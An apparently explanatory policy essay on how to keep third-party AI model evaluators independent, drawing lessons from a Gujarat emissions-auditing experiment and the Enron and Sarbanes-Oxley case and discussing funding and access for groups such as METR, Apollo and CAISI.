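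The result counts against the accord, which has the main features of the old system. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether the random assignment, the common fund or the repeated measurements had the most effect. Leniency is also harder to detect in model evaluations. An inspector can measure a chimney's emissions twice and compare the numbers, but two competent evaluators could examine the same model and disagree for good reasons.

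Financial auditing shows the risk of letting auditors do other business with their clients. Arthur Andersen audited the energy company Enron while also earning large consulting fees from it, and approved accounts that hid the company's debts. After Enron collapsed, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 barred auditors from selling many other services to listed companies whose accounts they audit. It also made a committee of independent directors responsible for hiring the auditor and created a public body to inspect audit firms. The accord includes a similar board committee but has no ban on other business and no inspector. In their open letter, the evaluators ask for something close to the ban, which would rule out arrangements like Accenture's joint business group with Anthropic.

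An outside review can uncover problems even when the developer picks the reviewer, partly because employees look harder when they know someone will check. Anthropic found its fourth incident while preparing transcripts for METR, an evaluator it had agreed to work with, and then disclosed the incident. METR and Apollo also depend on their reputations, since a developer gains little from the approval of a group that nobody trusts.

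Non-profits that fund their own work avoid the problem of fees but still need the developer's permission to continue. METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents ran for an initial eight weeks. A developer that disliked a report could let such an agreement lapse, and the public might never learn why. OpenAI did not pay the reviewers of the Hugging Face attack, but they admitted that worries about discouraging other developers had affected some of their edits.

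Having someone other than the developer pay therefore solves only part of the problem. A common fund, perhaps financed by a levy on developers, could pay for evaluations, and an agency could assign the evaluators and negotiate their access, as Thurnherr and colleagues suggested. Random assignment would be difficult at first because so few groups are qualified. METR, for example, is already working with Anthropic and OpenAI, and UK AISI wants its help too. For now, it might be more practical to require developers to publish their reasons if they end an evaluator's access early.

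Repeated checks on auditors' work, the remaining part of the Gujarat experiment, would need a capable public body. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) contrasts AI with cars, which federal researchers crash-test themselves before publishing the data and setting national standards. CAISI is the obvious body to check AI auditors, but Anthropic alone expects to invest an average of at least 20 times CAISI's budget in AI safety each year under its plan with Accenture.
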